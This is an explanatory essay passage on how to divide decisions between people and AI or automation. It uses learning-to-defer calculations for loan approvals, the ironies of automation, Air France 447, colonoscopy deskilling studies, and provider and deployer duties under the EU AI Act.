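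By 1954 there were about 20 comparisons of clinical and statistical prediction. Meehl concluded that they strongly favoured statistical prediction, according to *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of his work. In a 1996 preface, reproduced in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl counted 136 studies from many fields and found the clinician more accurate in no more than 5% of them. The rest include draws as well as wins for the formula, but a draw is still a reason to use the formula if it costs less.

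Meehl nevertheless described a case in which a person should override the formula. Suppose an equation gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then we hear that the professor has just broken a leg. We know about the injury for certain, and it will almost certainly keep the professor from going. The equation leaves it out because too few professors in the data had broken legs.

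Few overrides are as well founded as this one. When a decision is yes or no, overriding the formula corrects an error if the formula was wrong and creates one if it was right. A batch of overrides therefore reduces errors only if the formula was wrong in more than half of the batch. Suppose a system misjudges 80 of 1,000 loan applications, and an officer overrides it 100 times, correcting 40 errors and turning 60 good decisions into bad ones. The officer has caught half of the system's mistakes, but the total number of errors has risen from 80 to 100.

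A bank could allow for broken-leg cases by letting officers override the score only for a definite fact that the model does not use, such as a signed contract for a job that starts next month. Officers would then have much less room to act on a general feeling about the applicant.

### Four stages, each with its own level of automation

Fitts and Meehl compared people and machines on whole functions. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic.

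In lending, the software might fetch the credit record and calculate the score without any help, making the first two stages fully automatic. The third stage can be automated to different degrees. At a low level, the system shows the officer several options, and at a higher level it recommends one for approval. At a still higher level, a refusal takes effect unless the officer objects within a day, and at the highest level the system refuses the loan immediately. The fourth stage, sending the letter or paying out the money, can be automatic even if an officer made every decision.

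Parasuraman and colleagues chose the levels primarily by their effects on the person: mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. The reliability of the automation and the risks of a wrong decision were secondary criteria. Automation at one stage can change how well a person performs the next, so an officer who no longer reads files may become worse at deciding about them.

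*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (Zheng, Pan and Lan, 2026) draws on the four stages for research that people and AI carry out together, and separates who performs an activity from who has authority over the resulting decision. For example, an AI may generate a hypothesis, while one person authorises the experiment and another can stop it. This separation offers a compromise with those who want a person to make the final decision, since the work in the first two stages could go to whoever does it better, while the decision in the third is left to whoever has authority over it.

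The compromise is less stable than it looks. As Zheng and colleagues point out, whoever controls which evidence and alternatives others see can shape a decision without any formal right to approve it. If the software picks the three facts that appear on the officer's screen, the officer still has the authority to decide, but only on the basis of those three facts.

### The deferral rule

Comparing error rates gives a more exact rule for dividing tasks than listing strengths. In computer science, the study of when a model should pass a decision to an expert is called "learning to defer". *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) credits Madras and colleagues with the first version that included human experts' decisions in the cost function. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) notes that the expert can also be another model, so the mathematics does not require the expert to be human.

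The rule is to send a case to a person if

A(x) > P(x) + c

Here x is everything observable about the case before anyone decides it, such as the applicant's income and the type of loan. The loss measures how bad a decision turns out to be. In the simplest version, it is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. The expected loss is the average loss over all cases with the same x, which with this simple loss is the error rate. A(x) is the AI's expected loss and P(x) is the person's. The last term, c, is the cost of the person's time, in the same units as the loss. If a wrong decision costs the bank €1,000 on average and an officer's review costs €20, then c is 0.02.

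*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) derives a rule of this form as the best possible one when the AI is already fixed and the only choice left is whether the AI or a person handles each task, as when a bank has bought a finished system.

Suppose the bank receives 1,000 applications, of which 900 are routine and 100 unusual. The AI errs on 2% of the routine cases and 30% of the unusual ones, while the officers err on 5% and 10%.

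| Who decides | Errors in 900 routine cases | Errors in 100 unusual cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 18 | 30 | 48 |
| People alone | 45 | 10 | 55 |
| AI for routine cases, people for unusual ones | 18 | 10 | 28 |

Splitting the cases between the AI and the officers produces 20 fewer errors than giving them all to the AI, even though the AI is better overall, and 27 fewer than giving them all to officers. The cost of the officers' time hardly matters here, because having an officer review an unusual case reduces the expected loss by 0.20, ten times the cost of the review.

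The total is 28 errors only if every application is sorted correctly, but some unusual applications will look routine and some routine ones will look unusual. If a share r of each kind goes to the wrong side, officers receive 900r routine cases and make an average of 0.03 extra errors on each, which adds 27r errors. The AI keeps 100r unusual cases and makes an average of 0.20 extra errors on each, which adds 20r. The new total is 28 + 47r, which is lower than the 48 errors the AI would make alone as long as r is below 20/47, or about 43%. Sorting by coin toss would give 51.5 errors, so the router has to be somewhat better than chance, but it can sort quite poorly and still reduce errors.

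Bad sorting wastes officers' time well before that point. They receive 100 + 800r cases, which is 180 if one case in ten is missorted. If the bank counts each review as 0.02 of an error, the total becomes 30 + 63r errors, and the split beats the AI alone only if r is below about 29%.

If the AI improves until it errs on only 8% of the unusual cases, it makes 18 + 8 = 26 errors alone, while the split still makes 28. The officers are then no longer better at anything, so the rule gives them no cases, even if their time is free. If their time costs 0.02 per case, the rule gives the unusual cases to the AI once its error rate on them falls to 12%.

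People who favour the rule accept this result, with good reason, since keeping officers on the unusual cases would then mean two more wrong decisions per 1,000 applicants. But "unusual" is a coarse label, and the AI could err on 8% of these cases on average and still do badly on the ten that involve, say, income from abroad. The officers may get those ten back, but only if the router can recognise them, because the rule can only use differences that a person or system can observe in advance.

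### Why the best AI to hand work to may not be the best AI

So far the bank has taken the AI as given, but the company that builds the AI can design it for the cases that people will actually hand over. In *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025) study a delegate, meaning an AI that acts without anyone reviewing its choice. In their model, the person decides which cases to hand over, and neither side has all the facts. Cases that look identical to the person form a category, which the person must keep or hand over as a whole. The AI has different information and therefore different categories.

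One of their examples is a shopping agent. The buyer knows how much they need an item, and the agent knows the state of the market. Another is a small grid of numbers, which one can read as the right price to pay in each of 16 equally likely situations. The buyer knows only which row applies, and the agent knows only which column.

| | Market 1 | Market 2 | Market 3 | Market 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
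| Need 1 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Need 2 | 0 | 8 | 40 | 0 |
| Need 3 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Need 4 | 8 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| *Price paid by the best AI working alone* | 14 | 12 | 40 | 10 |
| *Price paid by the best delegate* | 5.3 | 2.7 | 40 | 0 |

The loss is the square of the gap between the price paid and the right price, so a gap of 10 gives a loss of 100. A buyer alone does best to pay the average of the row, for an average loss of 204. An AI alone does best to pay the average of the column, for almost the same average loss, 202.

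The buyer is always right about the third need, where the price is 40 in every market, and hands the other three to the AI. With the best standalone AI, the pair's loss falls to 54.5. But this AI still pays 14 in the first market because its average includes a 40 from the third need, which it never receives. If the designer leaves that need out of the average, the AI pays 5.3 and the pair's loss also falls to 5.3. Working alone, the redesigned AI would have a loss of 268, which is worse than both the standalone AI and the buyer.

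The gap can be far bigger. Greenwood and colleagues prove that in some families of problems, the pair's loss grows without limit if the AI is the one that performs best alone, but stays constant if it is the best delegate. A bank whose officers will decide some kinds of application themselves may therefore choose the wrong system if it buys the one with the highest overall accuracy.

To find the best delegate, the designer has to choose which of the person's categories the AI should serve, and 20 categories already give more than a million possible choices. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large instance quickly, though Greenwood and colleagues give efficient methods for several broad classes. A more practical approach is to release an AI, watch where people use it, retrain it on those cases and repeat. This can settle on a design that is better than similar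 ones but not the best overall, though it often performed quite well in their simulations.

The model assumes that people know, for each category, whether they or the AI do better. They might learn this from experience or from other users. Green's examples of police and judges who misjudged algorithms suggest that many would learn it slowly or wrongly, and such mistakes cause larger losses with a specialised delegate. If the buyer handed over the third need by accident, the loss would be 590 with the standalone AI and about 1,049 with the delegate. A company that sells a delegate would have to state clearly which cases it is for, since its advantage depends on people using it only for those cases.

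### Value choices and new conditions

The calculations above count all errors equally, but an applicant might well disagree with that. Refusing someone who would have repaid harms the applicant, while lending to someone who defaults mainly harms the bank. In the 100 unusual cases, the improved AI makes 8 errors and the officers make 10. Suppose that 6 of the AI's errors are wrongful refusals and 2 are bad loans, and that the officers make 3 wrongful refusals and 7 bad loans. If a wrongful refusal counts three times as much as a bad loan, the AI's loss is 20 and the officers' is 16, so under the rule all 100 cases go back to the officers. The same happens whenever a wrongful refusal counts more than five thirds as much as a bad loan.

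No accuracy test can determine that weight. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) defines the loss as the ordinary classification error when the system answers and a separate cost when it defers, and adds that these costs can be chosen in many ways. Someone has to choose them, and in a bank that person will probably be more affected by bad loans than by wrongful refusals.

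Supporters reply that every way of dividing the work involves such weights. An officer who refuses doubtful cases "to be safe" has also decided that a wrongful refusal matters little, but nobody can see that decision. In a formula, the weight is a number that a regulator or a court could read and reject. I think this reply succeeds against anyone who prefers unaided judgement on the grounds that it has no hidden values, though the number helps applicants only if the bank has to disclose it.

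The formula works less well for the claim that people are owed a human hearing. A supporter can add a penalty, k, for every refusal that no person has considered, so that a case goes to an officer if A(x) + k > P(x) + c. If k is large, people decide everything, and if it is zero, the claim has no weight. Counting errors can't determine k. Its value depends on the outcome of the argument about authority, which the formula can't settle.

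The other main objection is that the AI's 2% error rate comes from past applications and may no longer hold after a jump in interest rates or the closure of a large local employer. Fitts and colleagues valued people in such situations because a trained operator can usually adapt to a unique and unforeseen problem. They mentioned automatic telephone exchanges that had broken down completely in disasters, when, according to informed opinion, human operators could have put at least some calls through.

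One reply is that the officers' 5% also comes from the past, and nobody has shown that it would hold up better. Another is to keep measuring and adjust the routing to the results. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* examines routers that learn this way. It distinguishes full information, where the router learns how every available option would have done, from "bandit feedback", where it learns only the result of the option it chose.

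Lending falls somewhere between the two. If the bank grants a loan, it eventually learns whether the AI's forecast was right, even if an officer made the decision. But it does not learn how an officer would have judged a case that went straight to the AI unless it pays one to review it. If it refuses the loan, it never learns whether the applicant would have repaid.

The bank could have officers independently assess a random 2% of the routine cases while the AI's decision stands. That is 18 reviews per 1,000 applications, costing €360. At the old error rates, the expected number of errors in those 18 cases is 0.36 for the AI and 0.9 for the officers, so a useful comparison would take a long time. After 50,000 applications, the expected numbers are 18 and 45, a clear difference. To learn about wrongful refusals, the bank would also have to lend to some applicants it would normally reject,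 and accept the losses.

Such checks matter most once the AI handles every case, because the bank then has no other current measure of P(x) and its officers get little practice. Fitts and colleagues noticed the same problem with pilots, who may lose some of their manual flying skill if they rely too much on the autopilot. If conditions then change and the AI's errors rise, the bank may follow the rule and send cases back to officers based on an error rate they achieved years earlier.

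## The case against dividing tasks by a list of strengths

The deferral rule divides the work according to the officers' error rate, which it treats as fixed. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, object that dividing the work can change that rate. If the scoring system takes over the 900 routine applications, the officers who keep the 100 unusual ones have a different job. They see far fewer ordinary applicants to compare the unusual ones with, and every case they handle is hard. The rule assigned them these cases based on a 10% error rate from their old job, which may not hold in the new one.

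The psychologist Nehemiah Jordan made an early version of this objection in 1963. Jordan accepted that the facts in Fitts's list were correct but thought it a mistake to compare people with machines at all. To compare them, an engineer has to describe the human task in terms that also fit a machine, such as speed or accuracy. But anyone who can describe a task so exactly can usually build a machine that does it better, so the machine keeps coming out ahead. Jordan feared that engineers would design systems that left people out, and wanted them to treat people and machines as complementary.

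Jordan wrote that people were flexible but inconsistent, while machines were consistent but had "no flexibility whatsoever". That contrast is dated, because language models have some flexibility. Jordan's point about description has held up better. A bank that compares error rates counts only decisions to lend or refuse. The comparison leaves out the work an officer does in noticing a forged payslip or telling an applicant which document is missing.

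### What automation leaves for the person

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Bainbridge examined the work left to human operators after automation, mainly in the control rooms of process industries such as chemicals. Designers there automated because they considered operators unreliable, but they left operators whatever tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate. Operators could end up with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody had thought about how to support. In practice, they mostly watched the machine and took over when it failed.

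Giving the easy work to the machine causes trouble because doing that work keeps the operator informed. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. They used that time to build up a set of predictions and half-made decisions about the plant. An operator who has not been controlling the plant doesn't have these predictions and decisions when the alarm sounds, and they take time to form.

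After about half an hour, even a highly motivated person can no longer effectively monitor a display on which almost nothing happens. An automatic alarm can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Some plants made operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

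The plant uses a computer because it decides faster and takes more into account than the operator, so even a perfectly alert operator cannot check in real time whether it is following its rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If the owners installed the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it is unclear why that judgement should prevail when the two disagree. Green's objection to human oversight of algorithms has the same form.

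The operator's skill also declines without practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with very few actions, while a beginner makes it swing back and forth around the target. An expert who has spent years monitoring may lose this fine timing and perform like a beginner. Knowledge fades too, since people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on skills that their operators had learned under manual control and that the next generation would never learn.

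The operator has to take over from the automation when the job is hardest. Something is probably wrong with the plant, so the usual actions may not work. The operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than average, but has the opposite. If the plant responds oddly, the operator may not be able to tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or their own last action. Better automation makes this worse in one respect, because operators get less practice when failures are rarer. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training people.

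### Four and a half minutes over the Atlantic

Air France Flight 447 is a well-documented example. On 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. Without reliable speeds, the autopilot disconnected, leaving two co-pilots to fly the plane while the captain rested outside the cockpit. The failure also removed the protection that normally keeps an A330 from stalling, or losing lift because the wing meets the air at too steep an angle.

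The speed readings were wrong for only about a minute, but the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed, stalled and began to fall. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, when the aircraft was already falling. It hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes after the handover, killing all 228 people on board.

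French investigators found that the co-pilots had received no training in flying by hand at high altitude, where the autopilot normally flies the plane. The stall warning was also misleading. It stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers rejected the data. This meant that lowering the nose, the correct response, could set it off again. Bainbridge had written that automatic systems "should fail obviously", but the crew never understood how this one had failed.

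A single accident can show how the mechanism works but not how common it is. *Driving automation* lists problems that investigators have found in fatal aviation accidents involving automation: boredom and inattention when workload was low, strain when it was very high, systems that did not behave as pilots expected, and over-reliance. Researchers at The VOID (2024), a collection of more than 10,000 reports on software failures, searched for incidents involving automation and narrowed 459 candidates to 189. People had to step in to resolve 75% of these incidents. This figure does not measure how often automation fails, because problems that software fixes unnoticed are rarely reported, but it does show that people still regularly have to intervene when it does.

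### Do doctors lose skill when they work with AI?

Until recently, almost all the evidence on lost skill came from outside AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied doctors who examine the bowel with a camera and look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen, and from then on the date of each examination determined whether the AI was used. This let the researchers compare examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

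Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they began using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, on days without AI, they did so in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The fall of 6.0 percentage points had a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

On days with AI, the rate was 25.3%. A trial that began after the AI arrived would therefore have shown a gain of 2.9 points over unassisted doctors, even though the same doctors had done at least as well without it a few months earlier, when their rate was 28.4%. The difference between the earlier rate and the rate with AI was not statistically significant after adjustment, so the AI may not have made its users worse. But an organisation can overestimate a system's benefit if it never measured how its staff performed before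 the system was introduced.

The study was observational, and the main alternative explanation is workload. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, 74% more than in the first. Doctors in a hurry might miss more, and Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long each doctor spent looking. The two centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls, which could partly be because those initial rates were high by chance. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination did not change.

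Three months also seems a short time for doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience to lose their skill at finding adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated, focused and responsible when the AI was off. That is closer to a change in attention than to the slow loss of skill that Bainbridge described, and it might be easier to reverse.

A Norwegian trial supports that reading, though not conclusively. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted patients in whom the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

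| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the rise among inexperienced doctors while they used the AI was statistically significant. After adjustment, neither group's results differed significantly between the first and last phases. Three of the six experienced doctors found fewer polyps at the end than at the start, and the other three found more.

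The Norwegian trial doesn't refute the Polish result. The Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether, so any effect may last only as long as people keep relying on AI. The Norwegian measure also excluded polyps under 5 millimetres. If the Polish doctors mainly missed small growths, which would fit the steady number of advanced adenomas, the Norwegian trial could not have detected the same change. Pedersen and colleagues also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline after AI was introduced, but doctors may have improved over that time for other reasons.

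AI may even help beginners to learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who had trained with AI had better quality measures in their later colonoscopies. They compared only six doctors, so differences in talent could explain much of the result. The review *Augmentation or erosion* finds direct evidence of lost skill from medical AI in one study, the Polish one, and treats it as an early signal. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that more research was needed and that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now".

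The Polish arrangement is more relevant to the bank, whose officers would keep working with the scoring system but would occasionally have to manage without it, when it fails or cannot score a case. The evidence gives the bank reason to test how well they do without it, but not to assume that they will do badly.

### Designing the joint work

Some critics want to abandon the question of who does what. In *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra* (the acronym stands for "men are better at, machines are better at"), Dekker and Woods (2002) argue that automation changes the work itself and forces people to adapt their skills and routines. An engineer who hands one task to a machine therefore also changes the work left to people. They propose asking instead how to make people and machines "get along together". *Modeling human-automation function allocation* makes the related point that dividing up tasks creates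 new ones, because people and machines then have to coordinate.

Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, turn this into two requirements. People must be able to see what the automation is doing and will do next (observability), and to redirect it smoothly when they see a need (directability). A stop button provides very little of either, since the user has to know when to press it and then do everything by hand.

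*Principles of Collaborative Automation* (2019) describes how this worked for programmers at the software company Atomist. Whenever someone saved a change to a program, the delivery software listed the steps it had selected, and each step turned green when complete. Anyone could click a step to read the record of what had happened. A programmer who saw an unsuitable step coming would still need a way to change it.

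For loans, the two requirements change how an officer can handle a proposed refusal. In the simplest arrangement, the officer sees a score of 41 and a recommendation to refuse, and can accept or override it. In a more open arrangement, the officer also sees that the system used last year's income, that the low figure accounts for most of the result, and that the refusal letter will go out at five o'clock tomorrow. The officer can enter the new salary and have the system recalculate, hold the letter, or refer all applicants from a recently closed factory to a person. These changes appear in the shared record, so the software does not send a letter that a colleague has put on hold.

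Observability has drawbacks. Bainbridge pointed out that if people have to follow a computer's decisions in detail, it may have to use methods and work at a pace they can follow, even when these are not technically the most efficient. Bainbridge also cited a study in which computer advice made overall performance worse, because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. Detailed explanations can also go unread, since an officer with seven and a half minutes per file will not read twelve reasons for each score.

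The time available for a takeover matters even more. Bainbridge's advice depends on how fast a failure develops and whether stopping is safe:

| Situation | What to arrange |
|---|---|
| Stopping is simple and cheap | Automatic shutdown |
| The process can wait several minutes | A person works out what is wrong, then shuts it down |
| There is some time, but not enough to think it through | Thoroughly practised responses, with frequent training on a realistic simulator; automate any steps that do not fit into the time |
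| The failure takes seconds and gives no warning | A reliable automatic response; if that is impossible and failure would be unacceptable, do not build the system |

If a car gives its driver ten seconds' notice before roadworks, its maker has to show that drivers can regain an understanding of the road in that time, or have the car slow down and stop by itself. This is in addition to the agreement about responsibility that the 2019 Japanese guidance required.

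Lending belongs in the first row, since a bank can stop sending letters and payments for a day without much harm. The difficulty is having enough staff to take over the work. If the bank receives 1,000 applications a week and officers normally handle 100, they must handle another 900 if the scoring system fails. At seven and a half minutes each, that is 112.5 hours of work, or three more full-time officers for the week. A bank that has dismissed those officers can still stop its system safely, but it has too few people to do the system's work.

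Operators also need regular practice, so Bainbridge suggested that they control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or else train on a simulator. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so the training has to teach general strategies. Written procedures cannot cover everything either, and Bainbridge thought it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply intelligence. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, see a similar irony in their own profession's reliance on training, procedures, design and automation, because these solutions may also enlarge the problems they are meant to solve.

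### Why the list has lasted

Defenders of Fitts's list reply that it was meant to express a general regularity, not to serve as a complete method. The regularity is that organisations automate a function when a machine does it better and otherwise leave it to people. The list is simple, covers many kinds of work and describes fairly well how aviation and other industries have divided their tasks. They add that more elaborate models gain precision by giving up generality, while theories of cooperation are hard to test and do not settle whether an engineer should automate a particular function.

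History also supports the list's defenders. The 1951 report warned about bored monitors and pilots' manual skill, and recommended that human tasks "should provide activity". Many later critics of the list were therefore repeating warnings from the same report. Fitts was less protective of the list than some of these defenders, and in 1962 he described making it as a trap and the result as "trivial and somewhat misleading".

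The defence works better for the list as a description than as advice. Companies may usually automate what machines do better, but that doesn't show that people can do the remaining jobs well. The critics still have to divide the work, however, because *Function allocation myths process and emerging methods* explains that someone must do so unless complete automation is both mandatory and achievable. Even a perfectly observable loan system must first send each application to either a person or the AI.

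Much of the conflict disappears if P(x), the person's expected loss in the deferral rule, can vary with how the bank divides the work. If lack of practice raised the officers' error rate on unusual cases from 10% to 16%, the AI and officers would together make 34 errors instead of the 28 the bank expected. The bank would still be right to divide the work, because the AI alone would make 48.

The conflict is more serious when the bank applies the rule repeatedly. As the officers get worse, the bank sends them fewer cases, and the lost practice may make them worse still. Each reassignment looks correct on the latest figures, yet the bank could end up without competent officers even if keeping them in practice would have meant fewer errors.

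The bank can test whether having its officers practise on routine applications is worth the money. Suppose that officers also judge 100 routine applications without seeing the AI's score, while the AI's decisions stand. At €20 a review, this costs €2,000, as much as two wrong decisions. The practice pays for itself if it keeps the officers' error rate on the 100 unusual cases at least two percentage points lower than it would otherwise be. The bank could give the practice cases to a randomly chosen half of its officers and compare the two groups' errors on unusual applications after six months.

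## Whether the provider, the deployer or the government should set the limits of use

So far the bank has decided which loan applications go to its officers and which to the scoring system. Before that, someone has to decide what the system may be used for. The software company could limit the scores to consumer loans in its contract, the bank could insist on deciding for itself, or a legislature could decide for both.

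The argument for letting the provider set the limits is based on its knowledge of the system. The software company chose the training data, ran the tests and hears from every customer whose scores go wrong, so it may know that the system fails on restaurant owners before the bank has refused one. Japan's current guidelines reflect this reasoning by having business users stay within a scope that the developer and provider have set. A provider may also refuse on principle to supply its product for some uses, even if it would perform well.

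Those who favour the deployer reply that test results show only how a system performed on the test set. The bank knows that its region lives off tourism and that many of its applicants earn almost nothing in winter. It also has to answer to the applicant and its regulator for each refusal. Providers have a reason to forbid too much, because they share the blame for a harmful use and gain little from an unusual but valuable one.

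Those who favour the government point out that the two companies can agree on any terms that suit them both, and that the applicant took no part in their contract. The argument is stronger if the deployer is a police force or an army. In a democracy, legislatures and courts decide what such bodies may do to people, so it seems odd to settle this in a supplier's sales contract.

### How the EU AI Act splits the decision

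The EU's AI Act gives the government, the provider and the deployer each a role. The legislature lists the uses that count as high-risk, the provider defines what its system is for, and the deployer has to keep to that definition. Under *Article 3*, the intended purpose depends on the provider's sales materials and statements as well as its instructions and technical documentation.

The same article defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI. A provider therefore can't ignore a foreseeable use just because it has forbidden it. If the software company can foresee that banks will try the scores on small businesses, it has to consider what would happen if they did.

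The provider must then tell the bank. Under *Article 13*, the instructions for a high-risk system must state its intended purpose, its tested accuracy, and the known or foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that could make it less accurate or create risks. Where appropriate, they must also specify the input data and give the system's performance for particular groups of people. For the loan system, a useful entry might read, "This system was tested on salaried applicants. Its error rate is 9% for seasonal workers and 3% overall." That would help the bank in the tourist region more than a general warning to use the scores with care.

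*Article 26* requires the deployer to follow these instructions, monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. The deployer must also inform people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them. If the bank has reason to think that even using the system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the system and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities.

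None of these duties applies yet. The rules for the listed high-risk uses, which include hiring and credit scoring, were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The law firm Cooley (2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for the listed uses will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for high-risk AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028.

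### A general-purpose chatbot that ranks job applicants

Suppose a retailer has a licence for a general-purpose chatbot and wants it to rank job applicants. Ranking applicants is one of the listed high-risk uses. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) treat a ranking tool as high-risk even if recruiters can override every result, because human involvement does not change what the system is for.

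The retailer's engineers write a small program that sends the chatbot a job description and a batch of CVs with a fixed prompt. The chatbot returns a shortlist with a reason for each applicant's rank. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, examines almost exactly this case and concludes that the retailer has become the provider of a high-risk system. *Article 25* transfers the provider's duties to anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The retailer has not altered the model, but it must now show that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight.

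The retailer is badly placed to do this because it has never seen the training data. The amended article requires the chatbot's maker to supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. But the maker is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A retailer that ignores such a ban still takes on the provider's duties, but the maker does not have to give it this information or access.

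The maker's advertising matters too. Under the Commission's draft, if a maker presents its system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, those uses count as intended and the system itself is high-risk. A ban in the terms of service is not enough if the examples on the website promote hiring. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) thinks this may set a high bar, because many makers of general-purpose AI mention recruitment in their marketing. The possible outcomes for the retailer's ranking program look like this:

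| How the maker presents its system | Who has the provider's duties | What the maker owes the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Useful for almost anything, with no consistent exclusion of hiring | The maker | A system that meets the high-risk rules, with full instructions |
| For a narrower purpose, such as drafting letters, with no ban on high-risk conversion | The retailer | Documentation, known failure modes and access for testing |
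| With a clear and consistent ban on high-risk uses and conversion | The retailer | No help under the duty to cooperate |

A general-purpose chatbot will rarely fall in the middle row, where the retailer gets both the duties and the help, because its maker will usually either advertise it for everything or exclude high-risk uses altogether. The last row is less certain than it looks, because another paragraph of Article 25 requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing on the help they will give. Schnurr notes that this paragraph has no exception for makers that have banned the use.

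The case is less clear if nobody builds a program, but the retailer gives every employee access to the chatbot and some recruiters start pasting in CVs. In the Commission's examples, software that organises information from CVs into a searchable database is exempt, while software that scores applicants' suitability is not. Asking the chatbot how many years each applicant has worked in a shop is therefore probably exempt. Asking it which five to interview is not, but it is uncertain whether one recruiter's question changes the system's purpose for the whole company.

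Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, called these provisions a potential "massive time bomb" in a CEE Legal Matters article, because companies might become providers without realising it. Schnurr worries that a low threshold would turn many ordinary deployers into providers. Companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the series in which Schnurr's paper appeared, and some of these companies would benefit from a high threshold. But the practical problem is real. If one recruiter's prompt made a small firm a provider, the firm could hardly carry out a conformity assessment.

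A specialised tool avoids much of this uncertainty until someone changes it. In another of Schnurr's examples, a retailer buys a system that its vendor has assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The personnel department then uses it to choose staff for promotion, adds attendance records and has it analyse videos of candidates. This is probably a "substantial modification", which also makes the retailer the provider. The answer is less clear if the retailer only extends the tool to all its vacancies or lowers the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's own settings. The vendor could prevent such doubts by covering these changes in its first assessment, but that would cost it more at the start.

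AI agents fit the scheme worst. An agent with access to a company's files and email might start comparing applicants as one step in a larger task, such as filling next month's rota, even though nobody chose to use it for hiring. Article 25 covers people who modify a system's purpose, and Schnurr thinks it is poorly suited to a purpose that emerges from the system's own behaviour.

### Doctors and the label on a medical device

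In American medicine, the maker of a device sets limits on its use, but the deployer, usually a doctor, may depart from them. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises a medical device for an intended use, which it determines largely from the maker's claims in labelling and advertising. The maker generally may not promote the device for other purposes, but a doctor may use it for them, which is called off-label use. Section 1006 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act protects doctors' authority to use a legally marketed device for any condition within a legitimate relationship with a patient. Under FDA rules, a device does not acquire a new intended use merely because its maker knows that doctors use it off-label.

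This lets doctors adopt new uses before the label includes them. Makers often have little commercial reason to test a device on children or on people with a rare disease, and a doctor who had to wait for such tests might have nothing to offer. Surgeons also used bone screws in the spine when the FDA had cleared the screws only for the arms and legs. Many patients sued over injuries, but in 1998 the FDA accepted several spinal uses. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), which grew out of those lawsuits, the US Supreme Court described off-label use as an "accepted and necessary corollary" of regulating devices without directly interfering with medicine.

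The same freedom exposes patients to uses that nobody has tested properly. Some surgeons used bone-growth proteins in the neck, although the FDA had approved them for the lower spine but not the neck. In July 2008 the agency warned that it had received at least 38 reports of complications over four years, some involving swelling that compressed the patient's airway. A maker can also profit from off-label sales without paying for the trials that would show whether the use is safe.

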